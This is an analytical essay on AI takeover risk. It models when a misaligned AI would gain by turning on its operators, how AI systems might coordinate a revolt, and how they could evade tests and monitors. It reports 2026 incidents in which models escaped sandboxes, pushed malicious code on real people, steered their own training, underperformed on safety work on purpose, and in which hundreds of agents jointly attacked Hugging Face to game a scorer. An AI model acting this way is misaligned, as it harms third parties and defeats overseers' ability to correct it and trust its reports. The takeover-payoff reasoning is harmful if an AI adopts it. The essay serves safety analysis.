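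Aversion to the means works similarly. Suppose the plan requires deceiving and harming people, which the system dislikes by 30 points whether it wins or loses. In the starting case, S drops to 70 and F to −30, which raises the threshold from 40 to 70 per cent. If the dislike is worth 60 points, the system would not gain even if it were sure to win. Carlsmith thinks that fairly imprecise training against such conduct might be adequate for some systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful.

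The value of cooperating also includes the chance to try later. A system that has a 30 per cent chance today and expects an 80 per cent chance in ten years can get about 80 points by waiting, if it is sure that it will still exist with the same aims. It should then act today only if its present chance is above 80 per cent. If its operators are about to replace it, and it values that outcome at 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Frequent replacement therefore has mixed effects. It removes systems that could wait for a better chance, but it may push others into early attempts with poor odds. Most of these attempts would fail, and people would learn from them.

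All of these numbers are the system's own estimates and could be wrong. An overconfident system would try too early, while an overly cautious one might never try, even if it would have won.

Sceptics sometimes point out that people live among others who do not share their values, yet hardly any of them attempt a violent takeover. This is because an ordinary person has almost no chance of seizing a country, can live tolerably without doing so, and would face prison if the attempt failed. Trade and law may keep AI systems cooperative for the same reasons, particularly if they can largely achieve their goals by cooperating. But the comparison is reassuring only while their chance of a successful takeover stays low, and human history offers little evidence about agents that could be confident of winning.

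### What delegation changes

The threshold depends on what the system wants, which S, C and F describe, and not on how much work people have handed over. Handing over work can raise p, which describes what the system can do. Suppose a system with a threshold of 40 per cent first runs an army's payroll, then its communications, and then its supplies and drones. Its chance of success might rise from 1 per cent to 15 and then to 50. After the last step it would gain by turning on the army, even though the system itself has not changed.

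This makes a good record less informative than it looks. Ten years of loyal service while p was 1 per cent are what anyone would expect from a loyal system, and also from a disloyal one that could do the sum. (The chance also depends on what other AI systems would do, since they might join an attempt or help to stop it.)

Delegation might affect the threshold indirectly. A system that values doing its job well could get more of what it wants as the job grows, which would raise C. Counting on this would be unwise, because nobody can yet infer a system's values from its behaviour with any confidence. That is a good reason to work on lowering p, the chance of success. Soldiers who can fight without AI and a power grid that engineers can run by hand both lower it, whatever the system wants.

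Monitoring also makes an AI agent's misbehavior less likely to go unnoticed, but that protection may be getting weaker. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, report that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A misbehaving agent can therefore become more likely to go unnoticed even if its operator delegates nothing new.

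### Christiano's fork

If a system did value success highly, it would probably have learned to do so in training. Christiano describes two ways this might happen. First, because people score AI systems on their results, a system may come to care about the score itself. It could then gain by falsifying what people measure, at first perhaps with flattery or false records. In the extreme case, AI systems disempower everyone, and nobody is left to correct the score. Second, a system may end up with an unrelated aim, such as its own survival. It would then behave well in training to avoid being changed, and take over later if it could. Christiano finds both plausible and thinks researchers could do a lot about either.

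One audience member asked why a system would keep trying more and more dangerous things. Christiano answered that it probably wouldn't, because most small acts of misbehaviour are mistakes for the system, since people notice them and give them a low score. Suppose a system wrecks the server it runs on and its developers train it not to. It might learn never to do that sort of thing, or to do it only when people won't find out or can't do anything about it. Either lesson avoids the low score, and Christiano says it is unclear which one training would produce.

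Correcting an AI system for misbehaviour can change its preferences, so that it places less value on successfully turning on its operators or is more averse to the means. It would then act only if its chance of success were higher. Correction can also leave its preferences unchanged and only make it better at estimating that chance. The two systems would behave alike while the chance of success stayed low. A fall in detected misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence that training has worked, since we would expect it after either change.

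Christiano fears that developers will fit their training too closely to the problems they are able to correct. He thinks that even if AI systems seized a country and people won it back, developers would be tempted to add the episode to the training data as an example of what not to do. Future systems might instead learn that a takeover attempt has to be bigger to succeed. He would rather developers treated such failures as evidence about how they were building AI. That would be hard for one with a faulty product and impatient customers. A company could compromise by training against some kinds of misbehaviour and keeping others only for testing. If the kinds it had never trained against also disappeared, that would suggest the system had learned not to misbehave, unless it could tell that it was being tested.

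Christiano also expected that if these problems were real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance. As of late 2026, there is quite a lot of evidence of bad behaviour, but much less about which of the two outcomes to expect.

### Whether today's models have stable aims

The inequality describes a system that has settled aims and weighs them against each other. The models of 2026 fit that description poorly. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the worst behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its most capable line of models, came from trying to finish a user's task by unwanted means, not from a hidden goal. The later Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was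 aware of breaking the rules as it did so.

This is bad conduct, but it is not yet an attempt to take power. If an AI system's goal ends with its task, it will usually end too soon for control of a country to help achieve it. That protection will weaken as companies give agents goals that last for months or years.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills in a simulated network with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the maintainer to accept it. It caused no real-world harm, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes.

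AISI's researchers then ran similar situations in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems. It is hard to assign such a model a single value for success, failure or cooperation, because its actions seem inconsistent with what it says about their consequences.

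Some AI systems have shown signs of more lasting preferences. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects examples of what it calls "sparks of scheming", which are not coherent enough to count as actual scheming. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, tried to steer its training to preserve its values. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. The motives often looked well-meaning. For example, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reasoned that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs. Good intentions would not guarantee cooperation in any case, because a system convinced that its values are right may care a great deal about keeping them, which makes retraining look worse to it and cooperation less valuable.

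The lack of stable aims protects people against long, patient plans, but it also makes deterrence less reliable, since a system that doesn't weigh consequences will not be put off by them. For now the more likely failure is a rash act that people can catch and reverse. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. After the summer's incidents, however, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, as it explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the next version, although he disputed the company's judgement about AI that speeds up AI research.

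### Better results, and models that suspect a test

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was less likely than earlier models to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that an AI system should not leave.

The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognise tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October over which of these explained why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. Their disagreement resembles Christiano's fork, but it concerns real models rather than hypothetical ones.

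The disagreement is hard to resolve because models sometimes suspect they are being tested, and a model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test. Anthropic reported that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

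A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's audits looked for cases in which a model's internal state connected its awareness of a test to a real choice. They found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

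Tests could be much less likely to catch misbehaviour if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in ten cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, 100 tests would almost certainly catch it. If it suspected a test 95 per cent of the time, it would misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of tests, and 100 tests would have about a 40 per cent chance of catching it. This is the worst case, because many models may behave much the same whether or not they suspect a test.

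A model's suspicion that it is being tested could even be useful, because a model that cannot tell tests from real work has to behave well in both to be sure of passing the tests. The July incident shows the risk of relying on this, since attacks on real people accompanied the belief that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good test results have become weaker evidence of alignment.

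In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on staying within authorised limits and on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). So tests can still expose such behaviour in a leading model, and a company will sometimes cancel a launch because of the results. If OpenAI trains this behaviour away, though, it will face the same uncertainty about what the model has learned.

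In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports searching about 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had reached real outside systems without permission. It found four incidents, all in hacking tests where the models had been told they were in a simulation, and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such behaviour was rare in those transcripts. However, Claude did the second stage of the review, so the result depends partly on one Claude model reporting another.

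No AI system has had a good chance of taking power, so neither tests nor records can show what one would do with that chance. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity, but a model capable of using a real one may also be able to recognize the fake. The fourth premise concerns how models would behave when p is well above zero, but the 2026 results are mostly evidence about how they behave when p is close to zero.

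## Whether many AI systems would act together

An AI system acting alone has little chance of taking power, partly because other AI systems would get in its way. In the world Christiano describes, they would oppose it, report it to people or help people repair the damage, so a single system that behaves badly is generally not a problem. The fifth premise is that enough systems would turn on their operators at once to overwhelm this protection. They would not necessarily need a secret agreement, because systems can also fail together if they share a flaw or if the first failures change what the rest stand to gain.

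### Correlated automation failure

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, published in 2019, Christiano warned of a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. He feared that some systems would behave well in training only because good behaviour brought them more influence. If developers give more power to systems that seem well behaved, an influence-seeking system's best strategy is to seem well behaved. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He was somewhat reassured that developers modify AI systems gradually, because a system might then settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence.

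At first, systems that sought influence would mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might steal money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to shut it down. People would understand the danger in general terms but struggle to judge its size. If they fixed every small failure promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to fund prevention.

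Eventually people would depend on so many of these systems that they could not recover if all of them failed together. A system might then expect to gain more influence from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from doing its job. Christiano expected the failure to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems would malfunction because the crisis put them in conditions unlike their training. Their malfunctions would add to the disruption and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions, while frightened people also made mistakes.

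Power grids already fail in this way. When a transmission line shuts down, its current shifts to other lines, which may overload and shut down as well. In August 2003, a series of failures that began in Ohio cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Engineers restored most of the power within days. Like the power lines, an AI system that malfunctioned by accident would have no plan to gain from the failure, but a system that used the confusion to gain influence might resist repair.

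Christiano includes both kinds of system in his story but does not say how many of each it requires. One reader who reread the essay found it too vague about whether the systems would need to control armies or only infrastructure, and about how well they would have to cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one at a time.

### Two stable states

Christiano partly answered the question about cooperation in a later talk, where he compared the systems to people deciding whether to join a revolt or a coup. A system that expects the others to stay loyal has good reason to stay loyal too, because they would crush it if it rebelled. A system that expects the others to revolt has little to fear from them and may gain by joining. Both situations are stable, so the same AI systems could serve people reliably for years or all rebel, depending on what each expects of the rest.

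Take a system that gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent, as in the earlier example. Suppose that a revolt has a 90 per cent chance of success if enough systems join, and no chance otherwise. If q is the probability that enough others will join, the system's chance of success is 0.9 × q. It gains by joining only if

0.9 × q > 0.4

which means that q must be above about 44 per cent. If the system thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that enough others will join, it puts its chance of success at 9 per cent and stays loyal. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance, its estimate rises to 72 per cent and it joins, with exactly the same aims as before.

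| Chance of success if enough systems join | Chance of success a system needs | How likely it must think it is that others will join |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | above 44% |
| 90% | 70% | above 78% |
| 50% | 40% | above 80% |
| 30% | 40% | no expectation is high enough |

People can therefore make a revolt less likely by lowering its chance of success, even if they don't know what the systems expect of each other. If soldiers who can fight without AI reduced even a united revolt's chance of success from 90 to 30 per cent, a system that would join only at 40 per cent or more would have no reason to join, however many others did. Christiano similarly argues that the systems' loyalty is stable where they would find it very hard to win, but that where they could easily overpower people, a few defectors might be enough to make the rest join.

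His main example of a possible trigger is a war, which would make it harder for people to notice and correct problems and make odd behaviour easier to hide. As some systems misbehaved, others could see that people were losing control and join in. Systems might also tell each other that the time was right, as human rebels do.

A listener asked whether AI systems might take over a single country first. Christiano replied that it depends on their aims. A system whose aims would be met by controlling one computer for 30 seconds needs no allies, so such systems would cause many small failures early on, and people could learn a great deal from those failures. The two stable states matter for systems whose aims are too large to achieve alone.

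### How a few systems could bring in the rest

The calculation above treats all the systems as alike. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of crowds in which people differ. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. Suppose a crowd has 100 people, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting unprompted. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

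If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody would join. A newspaper might report a violent mob in the first case and a lone vandal in a peaceful crowd in the second, although 99 of the 100 people have the same threshold in both cases and the average has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

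Suppose something then lowers every threshold by one. The two people who were waiting for two rioters now need only one. They join the first, which makes three, and the rest follow until all 100 are rioting again. A war might have this effect on AI systems by making a revolt of any given size look more likely to succeed.

If the crowd consisted of AI systems, a developer who tested each of them alone would find one that misbehaved in both cases, and could not tell from those results which group would revolt. Copies of a single model would behave differently from either group, because they would all have roughly the same threshold. A hundred copies with a threshold of 1 would do nothing until one of them malfunctioned, and then all the others would join.

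The model leaves out some things that would help people stop AI systems from acting together. In the model, there are no police, nobody changes their mind, and everyone can see how many others have joined. Operators could limit what AI systems learn about each other, and a chain of 100 steps can break at any step. But people would have to break it before it finished, and AI systems might complete all 100 steps in minutes.

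### World leaders and warlords

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the 2019 essay that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them to world leaders. It is not very likely that every world leader would launch a coup at the same time, he argued, even though humanity might already be unable to recover if they did. The leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to make commitments that still held after the catastrophe.

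Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that this kind of failure can happen without especially strong coordination, and gave China's warlord era as an example. After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, the central government lost control of the army, and military commanders in much of the country began ruling their own territory. Dai thought that today's world leaders refrain from coups for a different reason. Most of them, especially in rich democracies, could not do anything after a coup that they would value more than using the power they already have.

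The Chinese case supports Dai on the main point, because the commanders did not need a joint plan. Each only had to see that the government could no longer stop him. But they then spent years fighting each other, and by 1928 a rival government's army had defeated or absorbed many of them. AI systems that revolted without an agreement might also fight each other, which could give people an opportunity. However, people living under the warlords benefited little from their divisions.

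Dai's explanation of why leaders hold back concerns what a system would gain, so under it the answer also depends on the fourth premise. He suggested that AI systems might act because they expected people to take influence back from them otherwise, or because they could seize property in the confusion. Ngo then narrowed his objection. He wrote that the key issue was whether a group of systems that could cause a catastrophe and benefit from it would manage to coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He expected AI systems to reach that point eventually, but was quite uncertain. It would depend, for example, on how many powerful systems were aligned and whether attackers had an advantage over defenders.

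### Coordination among copies

In another online debate, one participant argued that people who talk about "the AI" launching a coup treat what could be a billion copies of a model as a single force with one purpose. Like human plotters, the copies would have to organise supplies, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards, and their intelligence would not remove these problems. Another participant replied that human plotters cannot copy themselves, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of one model and give them all the same update, so the copies' values would be much more alike than those of any nation's citizens.

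However, copies with similar values do not always have the same interests. Two copies that want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible share a goal, but two that each want a high score on their own task have different goals, just as two equally ambitious people may each want the same job for themselves. The score-seeking copies would cooperate only if they faced a common obstacle or had some inclination to help each other.

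In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that very little was known about how AI agents behave in groups, and that agents might soon interact with each other more than people do. By then there was already one large, unplanned example of group behavior among AI agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a target program by one specified route, but the test's designers had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible that way. The agents found weaknesses in the surrounding systems that let them communicate with each other and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. About 95 per cent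 were copies of one internal research model, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

The agents were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them, not to take power. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

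Agents joined quickly once the attack looked promising. On the morning of 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the message board were taking part. After one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose to more than 90 per cent within hours. This looks like the kind of cascade Granovetter described, although the agents may have responded more to the breakthrough itself than to the number of others involved. Nearly all the agents present joined, so most of the 500 that never took part were probably not running at the time, rather than refusing to join.

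Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* highlights the same kind of justification. It also reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at UK AISI, so this behaviour is not limited to one company's models.

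The agents' cooperation is relevant to the objection about copies. Each agent had its own task, but some ran experiments to help the others even though this was likely to make them fail their own. One agent organised much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR did not notice any agents benefiting from the work without contributing. Coordination sometimes failed. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated another agent, after which several adopted a way to prove who had written a message.

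These agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They all faced the same scorer, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. Ngo thought organised opposition from other AI systems would make coordination difficult, but these agents faced none. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But none of the agents tried to alert a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some of those thought it was not their job or saw no way to do it.

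Similar activity had already caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, which led to a security investigation the next day. The company paused some tests and replaced the affected system on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after most of them had joined the attack.

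By then the attack had already largely subsided. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. It is therefore hard to credit human oversight with stopping the attack at its height. OpenAI has also said that agents kept compromising more of its systems until 19 July, a period that METR did not investigate.

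The investigation had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions agreed with the company. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They had most of the relevant records, but far too many to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, although all the cases the researchers found were small tests. The broad account of what happened is probably sound, since it also rests on the messages themselves and on interviews with OpenAI's researchers, but the findings about why agents joined are less certain.

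The incident is evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves within days without a prior plan, and that seeing others break a rule can help persuade an agent to break it too. Cotra's takeover sequence begins with this kind of event. But the incident is much weaker evidence that agents with different aims, or from rival companies, would do the same against AI systems trying to stop them.

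### How cheating spreads, and what slows it down

An experiment can separate the effect of other agents from everything else that happened in July. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed only to pass, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

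Some of the results can be read as rough thresholds. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 17 per cent cheated when they could see no accepted cheat, 58 per cent when they could see one, and 68 per cent when they could see three. For an older model, GPT-4.1, the figures were 9, 86 and 94 per cent. A single example was enough for most of these agents, so their thresholds were much closer to 1 than to 50.

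Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Another explanation is that the record showed agents how to pass a test that every correct solution failed, which would explain why they also copied rejected cheats. If so, deleting a cheat from the shared record may work better than labelling it as forbidden.

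Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

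Warnings considerably reduced cheating. In one set of teams with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one honest warning, and 2 cheated after two. But a warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82 per cent of agents still cheated. Results also differed between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are generally safer.

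These were small violations on programming tasks, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. An agent that copies a forbidden shortcut may still refuse to join an attack on people. The experiments support the threshold model's premise that one agent's conduct can change another's, but they do not show what the thresholds for a revolt would be.

Agents sometimes organise against cheating as well. In September 2026 Google DeepMind researchers described an experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions to all the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. But another group of agents audited the fakes, warned their peers, refused to continue and filed complaints, without prompting from people. This is the opposition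 Ngo had in mind, and it came from agents of the same model. But it came too late to stop the fakes from spreading, so people who rely on honest agents would need to hear from them and act within minutes.

Companies could give every agent a simple way to report other agents to a person. The agents in July never used such a channel, and some did not see one. Reporting would not help if all the agents were disloyal, but in Granovetter's crowd, a single report that stopped the second rioter would keep the other 98 from rioting.

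### Teams that check less

The loyal state is stable only if AI systems notice when others misbehave and respond. They may fail to do so even if each one is well intentioned. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents behaved less ethically than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why.

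In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and saving money. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

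A single agent tended to favour safety, but a team of nine copies of the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers, often did not. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two slightly older models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so greater capability does not reliably make the problem worse or better.

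Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. This is partly a side effect of training agents to behave well by following instructions and not interfering with work outside their assigned part.

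Having the agents review each other's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably solve the problem. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the agents had a reason to hide anything. A misaligned system would have an obvious target in the safety lead, and the other agents might check even less because they assumed the lead was doing it.

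The study weakens the assumption that many AI systems will automatically keep each other in check. A company might run 50 agents, each of which would refuse to do something harmful alone, but none of which would treat stopping the others as its job.

### Whether different monitors would fail independently

If agents cannot be counted on to check each other informally, people can appoint several AI monitors to watch them, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 per cent of serious incidents. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.1 per cent of incidents. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness all three share, they will all miss about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times as many, and adding a fourth monitor with the same weakness would hardly help.

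*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines a similar problem in methods for training AI systems to behave well. Safety engineers often use several layers of protection, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed under the same conditions, they would all fail together a tenth of the time, and using ten would be no safer than using one.

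They compared seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as AI systems that pretend to be aligned, sudden jumps in capability, and collusion between systems. Three methods that fit easily into how companies already train AI shared almost all of their weaknesses: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI system's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if a system learned early in training to pretend to be aligned.

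Some combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a system that is pretending, but the two could collude to mislead the judge. Representation engineering looks inside a model for patterns linked to traits such as honesty and adjusts them. It does not depend on other AI systems being loyal, although a model that had learned to pretend early enough might trick it. Dung and Mai think the two methods together would cover nearly all seven weaknesses, if companies could combine them successfully.

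Their analysis is theoretical and, as they stress, exploratory. It doesn't cover monitoring, so it applies to monitors only by analogy. The analogy suggests that buying monitors from three companies may provide less protection than it seems to. The three models may have been trained in similar ways on much of the same text, so a trick that fooled one might fool the others. Monitors that use different kinds of evidence should be less likely to fail together. For example, one could read an agent's reasoning while another looked only at its actions.

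Some evidence suggests that AI systems can strictly judge conduct they might copy as workers. In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer caught nearly every cheat, while many of the agents doing the work went on cheating. But that reviewer had no stake in the result. A misaligned monitor would have to choose whether to stay loyal, like every other system, and might do so only while it expected the others to. Christiano argued in 2019 that any automated defence against influence-seeking systems would face the same training pressures as the systems it was meant to catch.

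Companies could test whether two AI monitors share blind spots by giving them the same 100 difficult cases. If each missed ten and their mistakes were independent, they should miss about one case in common. If they missed the same ten, the second monitor would catch nothing the first had missed. This would not expose monitors that passed every test and later joined a revolt, so at least one check should not depend on AI at all, even if it is as slow as sending an inspector to a hangar to count the drones.

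## How institutions could lose power without a revolt

Suppose AI systems gain nothing by turning on their operators and never act together against them, so the fourth and fifth premises are false, and suppose each system does roughly what its operator asks. Parliaments, courts and elected governments could still lose power. The economy and the state might gradually stop needing the people these institutions represent, or a few people might use obedient AI systems to push the institutions aside.

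### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known argument for the gradual version. It begins with why governments and markets give people much of what they want. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that governments and markets need people to do the work, pay the taxes and follow most rules without coercion. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

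Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, whether or not they care about those customers. Most customers can pay because somebody pays them to work. Wages and other pay for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century.

Governments have depended on people in a similar way. Many built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the regime.

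If AI systems could do nearly all of the work people do for institutions, and do it better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less. Firms would pay less in wages, so workers would have less to spend and would pay less tax. Police forces and armies would employ fewer people who might refuse an order. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people free to do more complicated work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people in almost every kind of thinking work, including the more complicated kinds.

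Some firms and governments would presumably prefer to keep people in charge, but this would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A company whose managers check every purchase would lose orders to a rival whose AI system buys in seconds. Governments would face the pressure from rival armies that Cotra describes. The law may give employers another reason to choose AI, because they owe human workers safe conditions and social contributions, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Students and companies may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which would weaken people's position before AI was good enough to replace them.

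In this account, people can lose power without anyone wanting them to. Fortunato (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*. Each decision to give agents another task can be sensible, but together the decisions leave people with formal authority but not effective control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let governments restrain companies, and voters restrain governments, can also spread a loss of human control from one institution to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence legislators and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise campaign against the rules that protect them, and weaker rules would raise its profits further.

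*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this sequence because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers disagree about how large those effects were. Reinforcement can also work in people's favour, since well-off voters can elect governments that protect their wealth. The argument therefore has to explain what starts the decline, and the most likely cause is the loss of paid work.

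People could lose power and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people are richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens, which is close to Bales's disenfranchisement. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

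### A state that lives on AI profits

A government could stop needing its citizens if its taxes came mostly from profits instead of wages. Suppose, for illustration, that a country of 20 million people taxes both wages and profits at 30 per cent, and AI then triples the economy but takes over most paid work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| Total profits | $400 billion | $2,850 billion |
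| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if wages fall by a tenth | $18 billion (6%) | $4.5 billion (0.5%) |

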